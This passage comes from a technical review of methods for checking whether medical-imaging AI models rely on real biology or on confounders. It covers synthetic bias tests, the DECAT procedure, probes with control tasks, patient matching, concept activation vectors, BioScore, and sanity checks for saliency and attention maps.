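The third remedy, training a separate model for each group, also reduced the differences caused by the bias effect. But the models differed by about 23 percentage points in detection even without the bias effect, because one group had mostly diseased brains and the other mostly healthy ones. With real patients, researchers could easily have blamed that difference on something in the images.

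The planted effects also provided a test of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted both the diseased region and the bias region. The signal in the bias region returned to baseline after reweighing but stayed higher after unlearning, which matched the pattern of errors. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable because the bias was in a known place away from the disease and the researchers could compare each map with one from the version without bias. A stain or scanner effect spread over the whole image would have no single region for a map to highlight.

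Later studies have used such synthetic brains to vary the strength of the bias (*Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, 2026) or to study which layers of a network encode it (*Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?*, 2024). The planted groups do not represent any real population, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that an expert has to choose the regions to deform. Real datasets also contain several biases at once, some unrecognised. Reweighing worked here because there was only one bias effect and the researchers knew which brains had it, so it may not work on real data. The warning that a proxy can raise accuracy is more likely to apply there, since any proxy with information about the label can do so.

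### When the features are already named

One might expect these problems to disappear if the features were ordinary anatomical measurements. Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, tested this with a successor to SimBA called SCAR. Their program changes the volume of a chosen brain region according to a variable such as age or a risk factor:

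target volume = (α × variable + noise) × original volume

The volumes it produced differed from the target by an average of 0.3% to 2.7%. The researchers then measured 32 brain volumes in each of 1,000 simulated people. They analyzed these volumes and the variable with five causal discovery methods, which are designed to infer cause and effect from data alone.

When the variable affected just one region, all five methods found the true link. The PC algorithm, the oldest type of method, also reported ten false links, some of them to regions in the other half of the brain. The two best methods, NOTEARS and DAGMA, each reported one false link, to a region beside the target that changed in the opposite direction. When two variables affected the same region, NOTEARS and DAGMA missed one of the two true links, while PC found both but also reported 15 false ones.

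Libert-Scott and colleagues attribute the false links to the fixed space inside the skull. If one region grows, its neighbours must shrink, so their volumes are correlated even when only one responds to the variable. This limit applies to real brains too, so a region whose volume changes with age may not be one that ageing affects directly. Patient data are also likely to be harder to analyse than the simulated data, because the simulation used simple linear effects, had no changes over time and did not let the methods propose that one region affects another.

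### How DECAT works

The simulations so far had one image per patient. If researchers also have gene-activity data from the same tumour, they can check whether a signal appears in both. An immune response, for instance, should affect both the tissue's appearance and its RNA, whereas a staining fault should affect only the slide. But differences between hospitals can also affect both kinds of data, so a signal that appears in both isn't necessarily biological.

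Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, developed a procedure called DECAT to distinguish these cases. The researchers, all employees of the drug company AstraZeneca, first tested it on simulated patients. Each patient has four independent sets of hidden factors: biology shared by slide and RNA, biology specific to the slide, biology specific to the RNA, and batch effects. The data are mixtures of these:

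slide data = βₛ × shared + βₕ × slide-specific + β_b × batch + noise

RNA data = βₛ × shared + βᵣ × RNA-specific + β_b × batch + noise

Each set contains 50 factors, and random matrices turn them into 1,024 numbers for the slide and 1,024 for the RNA. In the standard setting, batch has a weight of 0.75 and the others have a weight of 1. A separate equation determines the outcome:

outcome score = αₛ × shared + αₕ × slide-specific + αᵣ × RNA-specific + α_b × batch + noise

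The outcome is positive if the score is above zero. Setting all but one of the α's to zero makes the signal come from a single source. At the noise level used, an α of 0.5 means that this source explains half of the variation in the score.

In a harder version of the test, the outcome depends on slide-specific biology that is mixed with batch effects. The batch effects then act as a proxy for that biology, much as a staining difference might look like a change in tissue.

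Steiner and colleagues tested four ways of combining slides and RNA. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations of slide and RNA data that correlate most strongly with each other. CLIP trains networks to produce similar features for a slide and RNA from the same patient, and different features when they come from different patients. Both methods produce a single list of features for each type of data. The other two, JIVE and DisentangledSSL, produce separate lists for features shared by slides and RNA and features specific to one of them. The team used DisentangledSSL at four settings, which brought the number of models to seven. They trained each model on 365 simulated datasets, producing 2,555 sets of learned features, or representations.

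DECAT tests a representation on three new groups of patients. Group A′ resembles the training patients. Groups B and C have batch effects shifted in the same direction, by 20% more in C than in B. DECAT then calculates five metrics:

- **Agreement** is the similarity between the slide and RNA features of the same patient, minus the similarity for mismatched patients.
- **Prototype consistency** is whether a patient's slide and RNA features are equally close to a typical example. DECAT reports this but does not use it in the verdict.
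- **Localisation** is the AUROC of a probe trained on the shared features minus the AUROC of one trained on the specific features. It requires a model that separates the two.
- **Transfer** is the rank correlation, in group C, between the scores of two probes, one trained on A′ and the other on B.
- **Instability** is the difference between the scores in B and C. DECAT converts each score to a percentile of group A′ and calculates how far, on average, the percentiles in B would have to move to match those in C.

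DECAT compares each metric with the values obtained after randomly shuffling patients, outcomes or group labels, depending on the metric. A separate test checks whether the features predict the outcome at all. The verdicts are as follows, with the spurious one checked first:

| Verdict | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Spurious | Significant transfer and significant instability |
| Shared | Significant prediction, agreement and transfer; no significant instability; shared features predict better |
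| Modality-specific | Significant prediction and transfer; no significant instability; specific features predict better |
| No signal | No significant prediction, and not spurious |
| Indeterminate | Anything else |

CCA and CLIP have no separate lists to compare, so DECAT skips localisation for them and labels any stable signal as shared if the slide and RNA features agree.

### What DECAT found in simulated patients

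With 1,000 patients in each group, DECAT correctly found no signal 94–97% of the time when there was none. For CCA and CLIP, it also identified shared signals 95–98% of the time but never identified a modality-specific one. For JIVE, it identified 92–96% of moderate or strong slide-specific signals.

For CCA, the rate of false claims of shared biology rose with sample size, from almost zero with 50 patients per group to 22% with 1,000. More patients make a signal easier to detect, but they don't help identify its source when the representation lacks that information. Most of the false claims concerned signals present only in the slide or only in the RNA. The rate stayed near zero for JIVE and DisentangledSSL, largely because DECAT returned "indeterminate" in doubtful cases.

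Proxies were the hardest to detect. DECAT correctly labelled only 5–20% of proxy-driven signals as spurious, though for the models with separate lists it avoided a wrong verdict in 60–75% of cases with a strong signal. DECAT tests for instability only along the direction that a linear probe uses, and only between groups B and C, so it treats a proxy that changes little along that direction as stable. The same limitation affects direct batch confounding, where detection fell from about 45% to 4–5% when the shift between groups had a random direction unrelated to the confounder. In that case, DECAT labelled 72% of confounded signals as shared for CCA and CLIP.

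This limit probably applies to patients too. Similarly, in the earlier example, a texture feature passed external testing because the second hospital had the same type of scanner. A stable result is evidence only that the signal holds across the specific differences between the groups tested.

The simulation is also easier than real data in some respects. Its biology and batch effects are independent, but in real data they can be correlated because hospitals often treat different kinds of patients. Its slide and RNA data describe the same tissue, while real samples may come from different parts of a tumour. The mixtures are linear, although Steiner and colleagues also tried nonlinear ones. With those, detection of direct confounding stayed about the same on average, but the share of modality-specific signals recognised fell from 31% to 13% for JIVE and DisentangledSSL.

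### What happened with real patients

Steiner and colleagues then applied DECAT to 8,979 TCGA patients across 32 cancer types. They used slide features from the foundation model TITAN and RNA features from another network, and trained the same seven models on 4,938 of them. DECAT labelled confounded signals as shared in 94% of cases for CCA and 92% for CLIP.

These figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem. Nobody knows the true factors in these patients, so the researchers constructed the "confounded" outcomes by splitting CCA's combinations of slide and RNA data at the median. They called these outcomes confounded because they are related to cancer type, but elsewhere in the study they used the same kind of outcome as an example of a truly shared signal and counted the verdict "shared" as correct. They also divided the patients at random, so the groups had similar mixtures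 of cancer types and the instability test had almost nothing to detect. The result shows that DECAT can't recognise confounding by cancer type unless the mixture of patients changes, but not how often CCA or CLIP would mislead researchers about an independently known property.

The reassuring simulation result for models with separate lists held only partly in the real data. JIVE's rate of false claims rose from near zero in the simulation to 72% for the same constructed outcomes, which is unsurprising because its shared features are the same as CCA's. DisentangledSSL's overall rate was 12% at its stronger settings and about 30% at its weaker ones. The weaker settings had recognised modality-specific signals better in the simulation, but they recognised none in the real data. A simulation that assumes biology and batch effects are independent is evidently a poor guide to choosing these settings.

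The study's clearest result about real patients, which doesn't depend on DECAT, comes from a probe that Steiner and colleagues trained on CLIP's slide features. The probe predicted whether a tumour had more mutations than the median across all cancers. Its AUROC was 0.24 lower when they compared only patients with the same type of cancer. The drop was 0.08 for age and 0.06 for TP53 mutation. Much of the apparent ability to detect mutation burden therefore came from recognising the type of cancer. Cancer type is a real biological property, but a pathologist already knows it, and it doesn't distinguish between patients with the same cancer.

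The researchers also tested whether DECAT could have flagged the problem without data on cancer type. They gradually increased the share of patients in group C with an unusually high mutation burden. DECAT began to flag the signal as spurious at around the natural share of such patients, and did so almost always once the share reached about 40%, while the AUROC in group C remained high. Unlike preserved-site cross-validation, this procedure doesn't need a list of suspected confounders.

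But this test would also flag a perfect measure of mutation burden. If group C has a larger share of patients with many mutations than group B, its scores on that measure will be higher, so DECAT will find instability. The probes will also agree on the ranking, so the verdict will be "spurious". In this design, the verdict shows that scores depend on which patients are in the group. Showing that the model relied on cancer type requires a separate comparison within cancer types.

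Some evidence suggests that the warnings are still informative. For 16 mutated genes and five pathology foundation models, DECAT gave more warnings where AUROC fell more within cancer types, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. Some of this agreement could arise because stronger predictors are easier to flag and their AUROC can fall further.

A test on 1,038 breast cancer patients suggests that predictor strength does matter. DECAT flagged mutations in CDH1 in up to 56% of splits with one foundation model, but in only 8% with TITAN. Yet TITAN's features showed the largest drop in AUROC for CDH1 mutation, from 0.89 among all the patients to 0.49 among those with lobular tumours, a type of breast cancer in which this mutation is common. DECAT usually returned "indeterminate" for TITAN because the two probes did not rank the patients similarly enough.

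## How is a learned feature compared with a known property?

In real patients, researchers can often measure a single property separately, for example by counting lymphocytes in the tissue or sequencing the tumour, and compare a feature with that measurement. Methods of comparison differ mainly in how many other explanations for a match they can rule out.

### Correlation and adjustment

The simplest method is to correlate the feature with the property. In *MRI-based patient selection for active surveillance in prostate cancer using U-Found*, Lowry, Breto and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on prostate MRI and correlated its 128 features with 48 radiomic features, mostly brightness statistics, calculated separately for the tumour and the whole prostate. The correlations were stronger for the whole prostate, and the researchers concluded that the model captures the condition of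 the gland.

This is weak evidence about the tissue. Both sets of numbers came from the same MRI examinations, so they could agree because of gland size or scanner settings. The comparison also involves 128 × 48 = 6,144 correlations, and about 300 would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if none of the features were related. Lowry and colleagues suggest that the gland's condition contributes to the cancer's progression. But adding the deep features to clinical and radiomic data raised the AUROC for rapid progression only from 0.82 to 0.86, and this increase was not statistically significant in 144 patients.

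Researchers can adjust for a third variable by calculating a partial correlation, as in the earlier example of texture and volume. *Foundation-model-guided radiogenomic discovery linking cancer genomes to cancer scans* (2026) compared mutations in individual genes with features of the tumour on a scan, such as its volume. If larger tumours tend to have more mutations overall, almost any gene will seem to be related to volume. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line predicting each imaging feature from the patient's total number of mutations, and kept only the residual:

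residual = measured value − (a + b × total mutations)

They did the same for the measure of each gene's mutations, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of residuals. A straight line removes only the linear part of the relationship, so some confounding may remain. They also included genes with as few as five mutation carriers among the scanned patients, and one unusual tumour can change a result based on so few.

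Adjustment can show that a feature adds nothing to a simpler measurement. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) used a foundation model's features to predict the activity of four gene programmes, or sets of related genes, in 284 patients with breast cancer. After adjustment for the amounts of carcinoma, supporting tissue and dead tissue on each slide, the features still carried information about three of the programmes but added nothing detectable for the fourth, the basal programme.

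In the same study, predictions of immune activity from 54 features that count cells had a rank correlation of 0.518 with the measured values, compared with 0.561 for the foundation model. The foundation model could therefore be predicting immune activity mostly from the number of visible cells of each kind.

### Matching patients

Adjusting for many variables at once is difficult, and comparing patients within strata, as Dawood and colleagues did for tumour grade, also becomes impractical, because 15 yes-or-no variables define 32,768 strata. Matching avoids this by pairing each patient who has the disease with a similar patient who does not.

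*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) applied matching to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays from a New York hospital system. The model had an AUROC of 0.78, but hospital variables alone, such as which scanner took the image and how urgent the doctor's order was, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. The image features also identified the scanner almost perfectly, so the model could have been predicting fractures from signs of how the hospital had handled the patient.

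To test this, the researchers calculated how different each fracture patient was from each patient without a fracture, using Gower's distance:

distance = average over the variables of dₖ

For a number such as age, dₖ is the difference between the two patients' values divided by the range in the data. For a category such as scanner, it is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. If two patients of the same sex are 12 years apart in age, in a dataset that spans 60 years, and had different scanners, their distance is (0 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4. The researchers matched each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with the closest unused image without a fracture. They then tested the same model, without retraining it, on each matched set.

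| Variables used for matching | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, the usual choice, would not have revealed the problem.

The model's design helps explain this result. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept only the ten combinations of features that varied most between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of these. A thin fracture line would contribute little to that variation, so much of the evidence of a fracture may have been lost before the data reached the classifier. The training set also had only 572 fracture images.

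Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that other researchers had trained in Australia. That model first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.99 before and after matching. Fewer variables were available for matching in the Australian data, but accuracy that high is unlikely to come mostly from a proxy.

Matching doesn't assume that relationships are linear, but it discards most of the patients without the condition and can balance only recorded variables. A model that still detects fractures in matched patients could be relying on something that accompanies a fracture, such as swelling. Matching can therefore rule out particular explanations for a prediction, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

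### Reading a property from many features

The methods so far work best for a single feature or a single prediction. For a foundation model with hundreds of features, a probe can combine them, most simply as a weighted sum:

predicted property = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some patients and test the probe on others. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Histopathology Foundation Models for Kidney Digital Pathology Images* (2026), for example, used linear probes to predict the proportions of cell types in kidney tissue. The median correlation between predicted and measured proportions ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across foundation models.

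A probe can succeed even if no single feature closely follows the property. In the earlier example, the network's two features were the sum and the difference of dead tissue and immune cell density, and each had a correlation of only 0.71 with dead tissue. But a probe that gave each feature a weight of 0.5 would predict dead tissue perfectly, because the immune cell density cancels out. An accurate probe therefore shows only that the features together contain information about a property.

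Nor does an accurate probe show that the network learned the property during training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested brain MRI models on 546 people scanned at six sites. To compare tasks with different numbers of categories, the study used the score

(balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where K is the number of categories and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each category. Guessing gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. Probes on a model pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans identified the site with a score of 0.948. Probes on a network with the same design but random, untrained weights scored 0.956. A probe on the raw image, shrunk to 12 voxels along each side, scored about 0.95. The information about site was therefore plain in the scans, and pretraining had not created it.

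Rahbar also compared pretrained and untrained models on age, sex and autism diagnosis. With one random division of the people into training and test groups, a pretrained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons. When the results were averaged over 50 divisions, a pretrained model was ahead by that much in only one comparison, and the untrained model in nine. All the models predicted these properties poorly, so the study might have missed a real benefit of pretraining. It still shows that probe results need to be compared with results from an untrained network and the raw image, using more than one division of the data.

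### What control tasks add

A probe can also learn a task largely by itself, especially if it is more complex than a weighted sum. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this in language models. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They then calculated

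selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% accurate on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about the language model's features.

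For tissue slides, an equivalent control would give all of a patient's patches the same random label. If a probe could predict the labels of new patches from the same patients, it would be recognising the patients. Testing probes only on new patients prevents this memorisation, but a probe could still rely on a hospital signature that the new patients share with the training patients.

However, high accuracy on a control task doesn't always come from the probe's own learning. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe predicted random labels with 74.48% accuracy, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The study questions whether random labels can separate what the features contain from what the probe learns, since the features may already contain the information needed to predict those labels. In the slide example, features that identify patients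 would make the random labels easy to learn even for a simple probe.

### Comparing deep features with radiomic ones

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction and predict the deep features from known measurements. *What Fine-Tuning Changes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small two-layer network to predict a prostate MRI foundation model's features from radiomic ones. The first layer allows for nonlinear relationships, and the second is a linear map whose weights researchers can inspect.

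They then fine-tuned the foundation model, which means training it further for a specific task. They kept the small network's first layer fixed, estimated the second layer again from the new features, and calculated

change = weights after fine-tuning − weights before

The weights showed consistent, task-dependent changes in how the model responded to radiomic texture and intensity. These changes help describe the effect of fine-tuning, but they don't connect the deep features to tissue. The scrambled scans showed that even a radiomic feature with "texture" in its description may mainly follow volume. Many radiomic features are also nearly interchangeable, so a weight can move from one to another with little change in the predictions.

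### Concept activation vectors

A probe needs a measured value of the property for each image, whereas a concept activation vector needs only a set of images that show a concept, such as lymphocytes within a tumour. Unlike an ordinary probe, it also takes the model's prediction into account.

*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* was one of the first studies to use the method on tissue slides. The researchers chose six concepts with breast pathologists: low-grade cancer, high-grade cancer, lobular cancer, cancer confined to the milk ducts, fibrous tissue around the tumour, and lymphocytes within the tumour. For each concept, they collected at least 100 patches from regions that pathologists had marked, along with sets of 500 random patches. They passed the patches through the biomarker model and recorded the features in one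 of its later layers, then trained linear classifiers to separate the concept patches from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

The sensitivity of a prediction to the concept is its rate of change as the features move a small step along v:

sensitivity = v · (gradient of the prediction with respect to the features)

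The final score, called TCAV, is the share of patches from a class, such as ER-positive tumour, in which the sensitivity is positive. If the sensitivity is positive in 400 of 500 patches, the score is 0.8. The calculation uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept that hardly affects the prediction can score as high as one that dominates it.

The direction can be wrong if the concept patches differ from the random ones in more than one way, as the network with mixed features shows. Its risk score was 0.5f₁ + 1.5f₂, where f₁ was dead tissue plus immune cells and f₂ was dead tissue minus immune cells. Suppose that it scores patches, and that the concept patches have more immune cells than the random ones but the same amount of dead tissue. Then f₁ is higher and f₂ is lower by the same amount, so v is (1, −1)/√2 and the sensitivity is (0.5 − 1.5)/√2, or about −0.7. The negative sign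 is correct, because immune cells lower the risk score. Now suppose that the concept patches also have more dead tissue, by an equal amount. The difference in f₂ disappears, v becomes (1, 0), and the sensitivity is +0.5, which wrongly suggests that immune cells raise the risk score.

Some associations agreed with known pathology. For example, ER-positive predictions were associated with low-grade cancer, and ER-negative predictions with lymphocytes in the tumour. For the progesterone receptor, positive predictions were more strongly associated with low-grade and lobular cancer, and negative predictions with high-grade cancer. A model that uses grade as a proxy for receptor status would also be expected to produce these associations, so the agreement does not show that the model detects the receptor's own effects.

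The models predicted that mucus-producing tumours were receptor-negative, which contradicted known pathology. The researchers found this association by sorting patches into 25 clusters of similar appearance, having five pathologists describe the clusters without seeing the predictions, and comparing the descriptions with the models' predictions for each cluster. Mucus was not one of the six concepts tested with concept vectors. Concept vectors can test only the associations that someone thought to propose, so they are poorly suited to finding an unexpected proxy.

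### How BioScore measures specificity

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the most specific test so far, which checks whether a foundation model has a small group of features that tracks one cell type across the tissue but not other cell types.

The reference measurement comes from spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity across a tissue section. The version used here, Xenium, records the position of each RNA molecule it detects from a panel of about 280 to 5,000 genes. The laboratory also stains the same section with H&E, so researchers can count each gene's RNA molecules inside each image patch.

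BioScore covers 52 "cell identities", each defined by marker genes from published studies. For example, MZB1, IGKC and JCHAIN are markers of plasma cells, which produce antibodies. The amount of an identity in a patch is

average over its markers of log₂[(count + ½) / (expected count + ½)]

with negative results set to zero. The expected count depends on how common the gene's RNA is and how much RNA the patch contains. Suppose that an identity has three markers and that one molecule of each is expected. A patch with four molecules of each marker scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6. A patch with 13 molecules of one marker and none of the others scores 0, so a single very active gene is not enough.

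Vilars and colleagues first use a sparse autoencoder, trained on the patches without any gene data, to separate the properties mixed together in the foundation model's features. About 64 sparse features are active in each patch, out of a total of 6,144 to 20,480 depending on the foundation model. A larger set is more likely to contain a feature that matches a known property by chance, so they sort each model's sparse features into 3,000 groups. Each sparse feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the original features, and those with similar directions go into the same group. A group's activation in a patch is its share of the patch's total sparse-feature activation.

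For each group g and cell identity s, they then calculate

quality = ρ(g, s) − 3 × impurity

where ρ(g, s) is the correlation between the group's activation and the amount of the identity. Impurity measures how closely the group follows other identities. Some overlap is unavoidable, because different cells often occur together. If a group followed only s, its correlation with another identity s′ would be ρ(g, s) × ρ(s, s′). Any correlation above this value is an excess, and impurity is the root mean square of the excesses, with negative ones counted as zero.

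Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells. The group's expected correlation with B cells is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the actual correlation is 0.5, the excess is 0.2. If B cells are one of 25 other identities and the other 24 have no excess, impurity is √(0.2²/25) = 0.04, and quality is 0.6 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. If all 25 had an excess of 0.1, impurity would be 0.1 and quality would be 0.3. The formula therefore penalises a group that responds to many kinds of cell much more than one that responds to only two.

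Each identity is matched with the group that has the highest quality for it. A model's BioScore is the average of these quality values, weighted so that the 31 immune identities don't dominate. Without the impurity term, the best group for one identity was often also the best for another, so the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 distinct groups, depending on the model. Adding the term raised this to 46 to 51. It hardly changed the ranking of the models, so it matters mainly for deciding what an individual group can be said to measure.

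### What a BioScore of 0.37 means

The eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and three models trained on everyday images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. Training on tissue evidently helps, but the models trained on everyday images still reached about 60% of the best score. Testing an untrained network, the control that Rahbar recommends, would show how much of their score comes from network design.

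A score of 0.371 is an average correlation after a penalty, not the percentage of cells or cell types that the model recognises. The correlations are modest. For the 27 identities that Vilars and colleagues also tested with probes, the matched groups of the top model, Virchow, had an average correlation of 0.373 before the penalty. A correlation of that size accounts for about 14% of the variation between patches. Scores fall short of 1 partly because RNA counts in a small patch are noisy, which would lower the score of even a perfect feature. But choosing the best of 3,000 groups on the same patches used for scoring raises the result.

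The average also hides large differences between identities:

| Cell identity | Probe on Virchow | Virchow's matched group | Matched groups of everyday-image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.52–0.65 |
| B cells | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Hormone-producing cells of the pancreas | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.06–0.12 |

The probe does much better than the matched group for B cells, so most of the information about them must be spread over several groups. Everyday-image models also have groups that follow T and B cells about as well as Virchow's do, possibly because crowds of small, dark nuclei form a texture that a network can represent without having learned anything about tissue. For the pancreatic cells, the matched group does better than the probe, perhaps partly because the probe was tested on a section it had not been trained on, whereas BioScore chose the group using all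 the sections. For mast cells and one type of natural killer cell, no model had a group that followed them.

The test also checks specificity only against the alternatives on its list. The gene panels lacked the main markers of fibroblasts and liver cells, so the test would not penalise a group that followed both fibroblasts and its named identity. Another 25 identities were clearly present on only one section, where a group could match partly by responding to something else about that tissue. Each patch is 120 micrometres wide and contains many cells, so a group may respond to the surroundings of a cell type rather than the cells themselves. *CellPath-Bench* (2026) reduces this problem by sampling features at individual nuclei, but it uses probes, so it cannot show whether any one feature follows a cell type.

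A high BioScore does not validate every feature in a model. At most 51 of the 3,000 groups are matched to a cell identity, and a survival model built on the same features could give most of its weight to the unmatched groups.

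## How can one tell whether the model uses a property?

If a risk score is a weighted sum of the features, researchers can tell whether it uses a particular feature by looking at that feature's weight. But many models for scans and slides process their features further, through attention or extra layers, so no single weight is enough to tell whether the model uses a feature. For these models, researchers use heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that are supposed to matter for the prediction, or they change the image and see whether the prediction changes.

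### How heatmaps work

The simplest heatmap is the gradient map. It shows how fast the model's score S would change if each pixel became slightly brighter:

map at pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A gradient describes only small changes, which is misleading when the score levels off. Suppose a score equals the amount of lymphocytes in the image, L, but never goes above 1, and that an image has L = 2. Slightly more or fewer lymphocytes would make no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would be 0 without any lymphocytes. The integrated gradients method deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image:

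map at pixel i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient along the path

For L, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. Grad-CAM, another popular method, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map.

For slides, the usual heatmap shows each patch's weight in attention pooling. If the final layer is linear, the slide's score is the sum over patches of attention weight times patch score, where the patch score is what the final layer would give that patch alone. A slide with three patches shows why the weights can mislead:

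| Patch | Attention weight | Patch score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |

The slide's score is 0.5. An attention map would mark A as the most important patch and C as the least, although only C raises the score. The map also would not show that B lowers it.

Researchers also display attention in a way that can mislead. According to *DTFD-MIL* (2022), they commonly rescale the weights so that the lowest in each slide becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Every slide then has a patch at full brightness, even if the weights are nearly equal. The study always found strong false positive regions in the attention maps of slides without tumour.

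### Why a bright tumour could mean size or texture

If a heatmap for a survival model highlights only the tumour, the model could be using the tumour's size, its texture or both. For example, suppose the earlier four-by-four chequerboard, with brightness values of 1 and 5, is a small tumour on a black background. One model's score is energy, Σx², which mostly follows volume. The score's gradient at each voxel is 2x, which is 2 or 10 inside the tumour and 0 outside.

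A second model's score is the tumour's contrast, calculated from horizontal neighbours as before. The absolute value of its gradient is about 0.67 in the tumour's two outer columns, about 1.33 in the two inner ones, and again 0 outside the tumour. If the heatmaps show absolute values, they highlight the whole tumour and nothing else for both models.

The two maps differ in fine detail, but the difference would be hard to see in a real tumour, especially with a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. Even a perfectly accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence is, so the viewer has to guess which property of that location matters. Shuffling the tumour's voxels would distinguish these two models, because it would change only contrast.

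### Do heatmaps depend on what the model has learned?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a basic test of whether a heatmap reflects what a network has learned. They took networks trained on ordinary image collections and replaced the learned weights with random values, one layer after another, starting at the output. If a heatmap reflects what the network learned, it should change as the weights are replaced.

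Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as more of the network was randomised. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, gave the same maps however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values were soon unrelated to the original signs, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training. A map that outlines a tumour could likewise look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned.

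The result of this test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the relevant object and passed this modified test.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the randomisation test to eight saliency-map methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (air around the lung). A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Only Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and a combination of the two passed on both sets. Chest X-rays look much alike, so this threshold may have been easier to meet than one based on varied photographs.

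Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with the areas that experts had marked as diseased. Maps from the XRAI method matched those areas best, but XRAI failed the randomisation test on both sets. A map can therefore look right to a radiologist while depending too little on what the network has learned. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.224 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline the disease. The average of all the experts' outlines, used as the answer for every patient, scored 0.142, which equalled or beat most of the heatmaps.

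Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the pneumothorax images and compared the two networks' maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643, depending on the method used to make the maps. The maps may be unreliable, or the two networks may rely on different parts of the image, which can happen when models are underspecified.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). The methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating ten common conditions, according to Ridley's news report *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, and the heatmaps were more accurate when the model's confidence was higher.

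Agreement with radiologists is an imperfect test of whether a heatmap shows what the model uses. If a model recognised pneumothorax from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, an accurate heatmap would score badly because it would highlight the tube rather than the disease.

### Attention maps compared with other methods

A better test of a heatmap is to remove the regions it marks and see how the prediction changes. This is difficult with scans because something has to replace the removed regions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes one version that alters the most important patches first and another that starts from an empty image and restores them. Both give the network images unlike any real scan. Models that read pathology slides accept any number of patches, so researchers can leave some out.

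Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, used this to compare six methods. They ranked each slide's patches by their heatmap values, removed them in steps of 1%, and recorded the prediction after each step. They did this once with the highest-ranked patches first and once with the lowest-ranked first, then calculated

faithfulness = average prediction (lowest first) − average prediction (highest first)

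If the average is 0.8 when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first and 0.3 when the highest-ranked are removed first, faithfulness is the difference, 0.5. A random ranking should give about 0.

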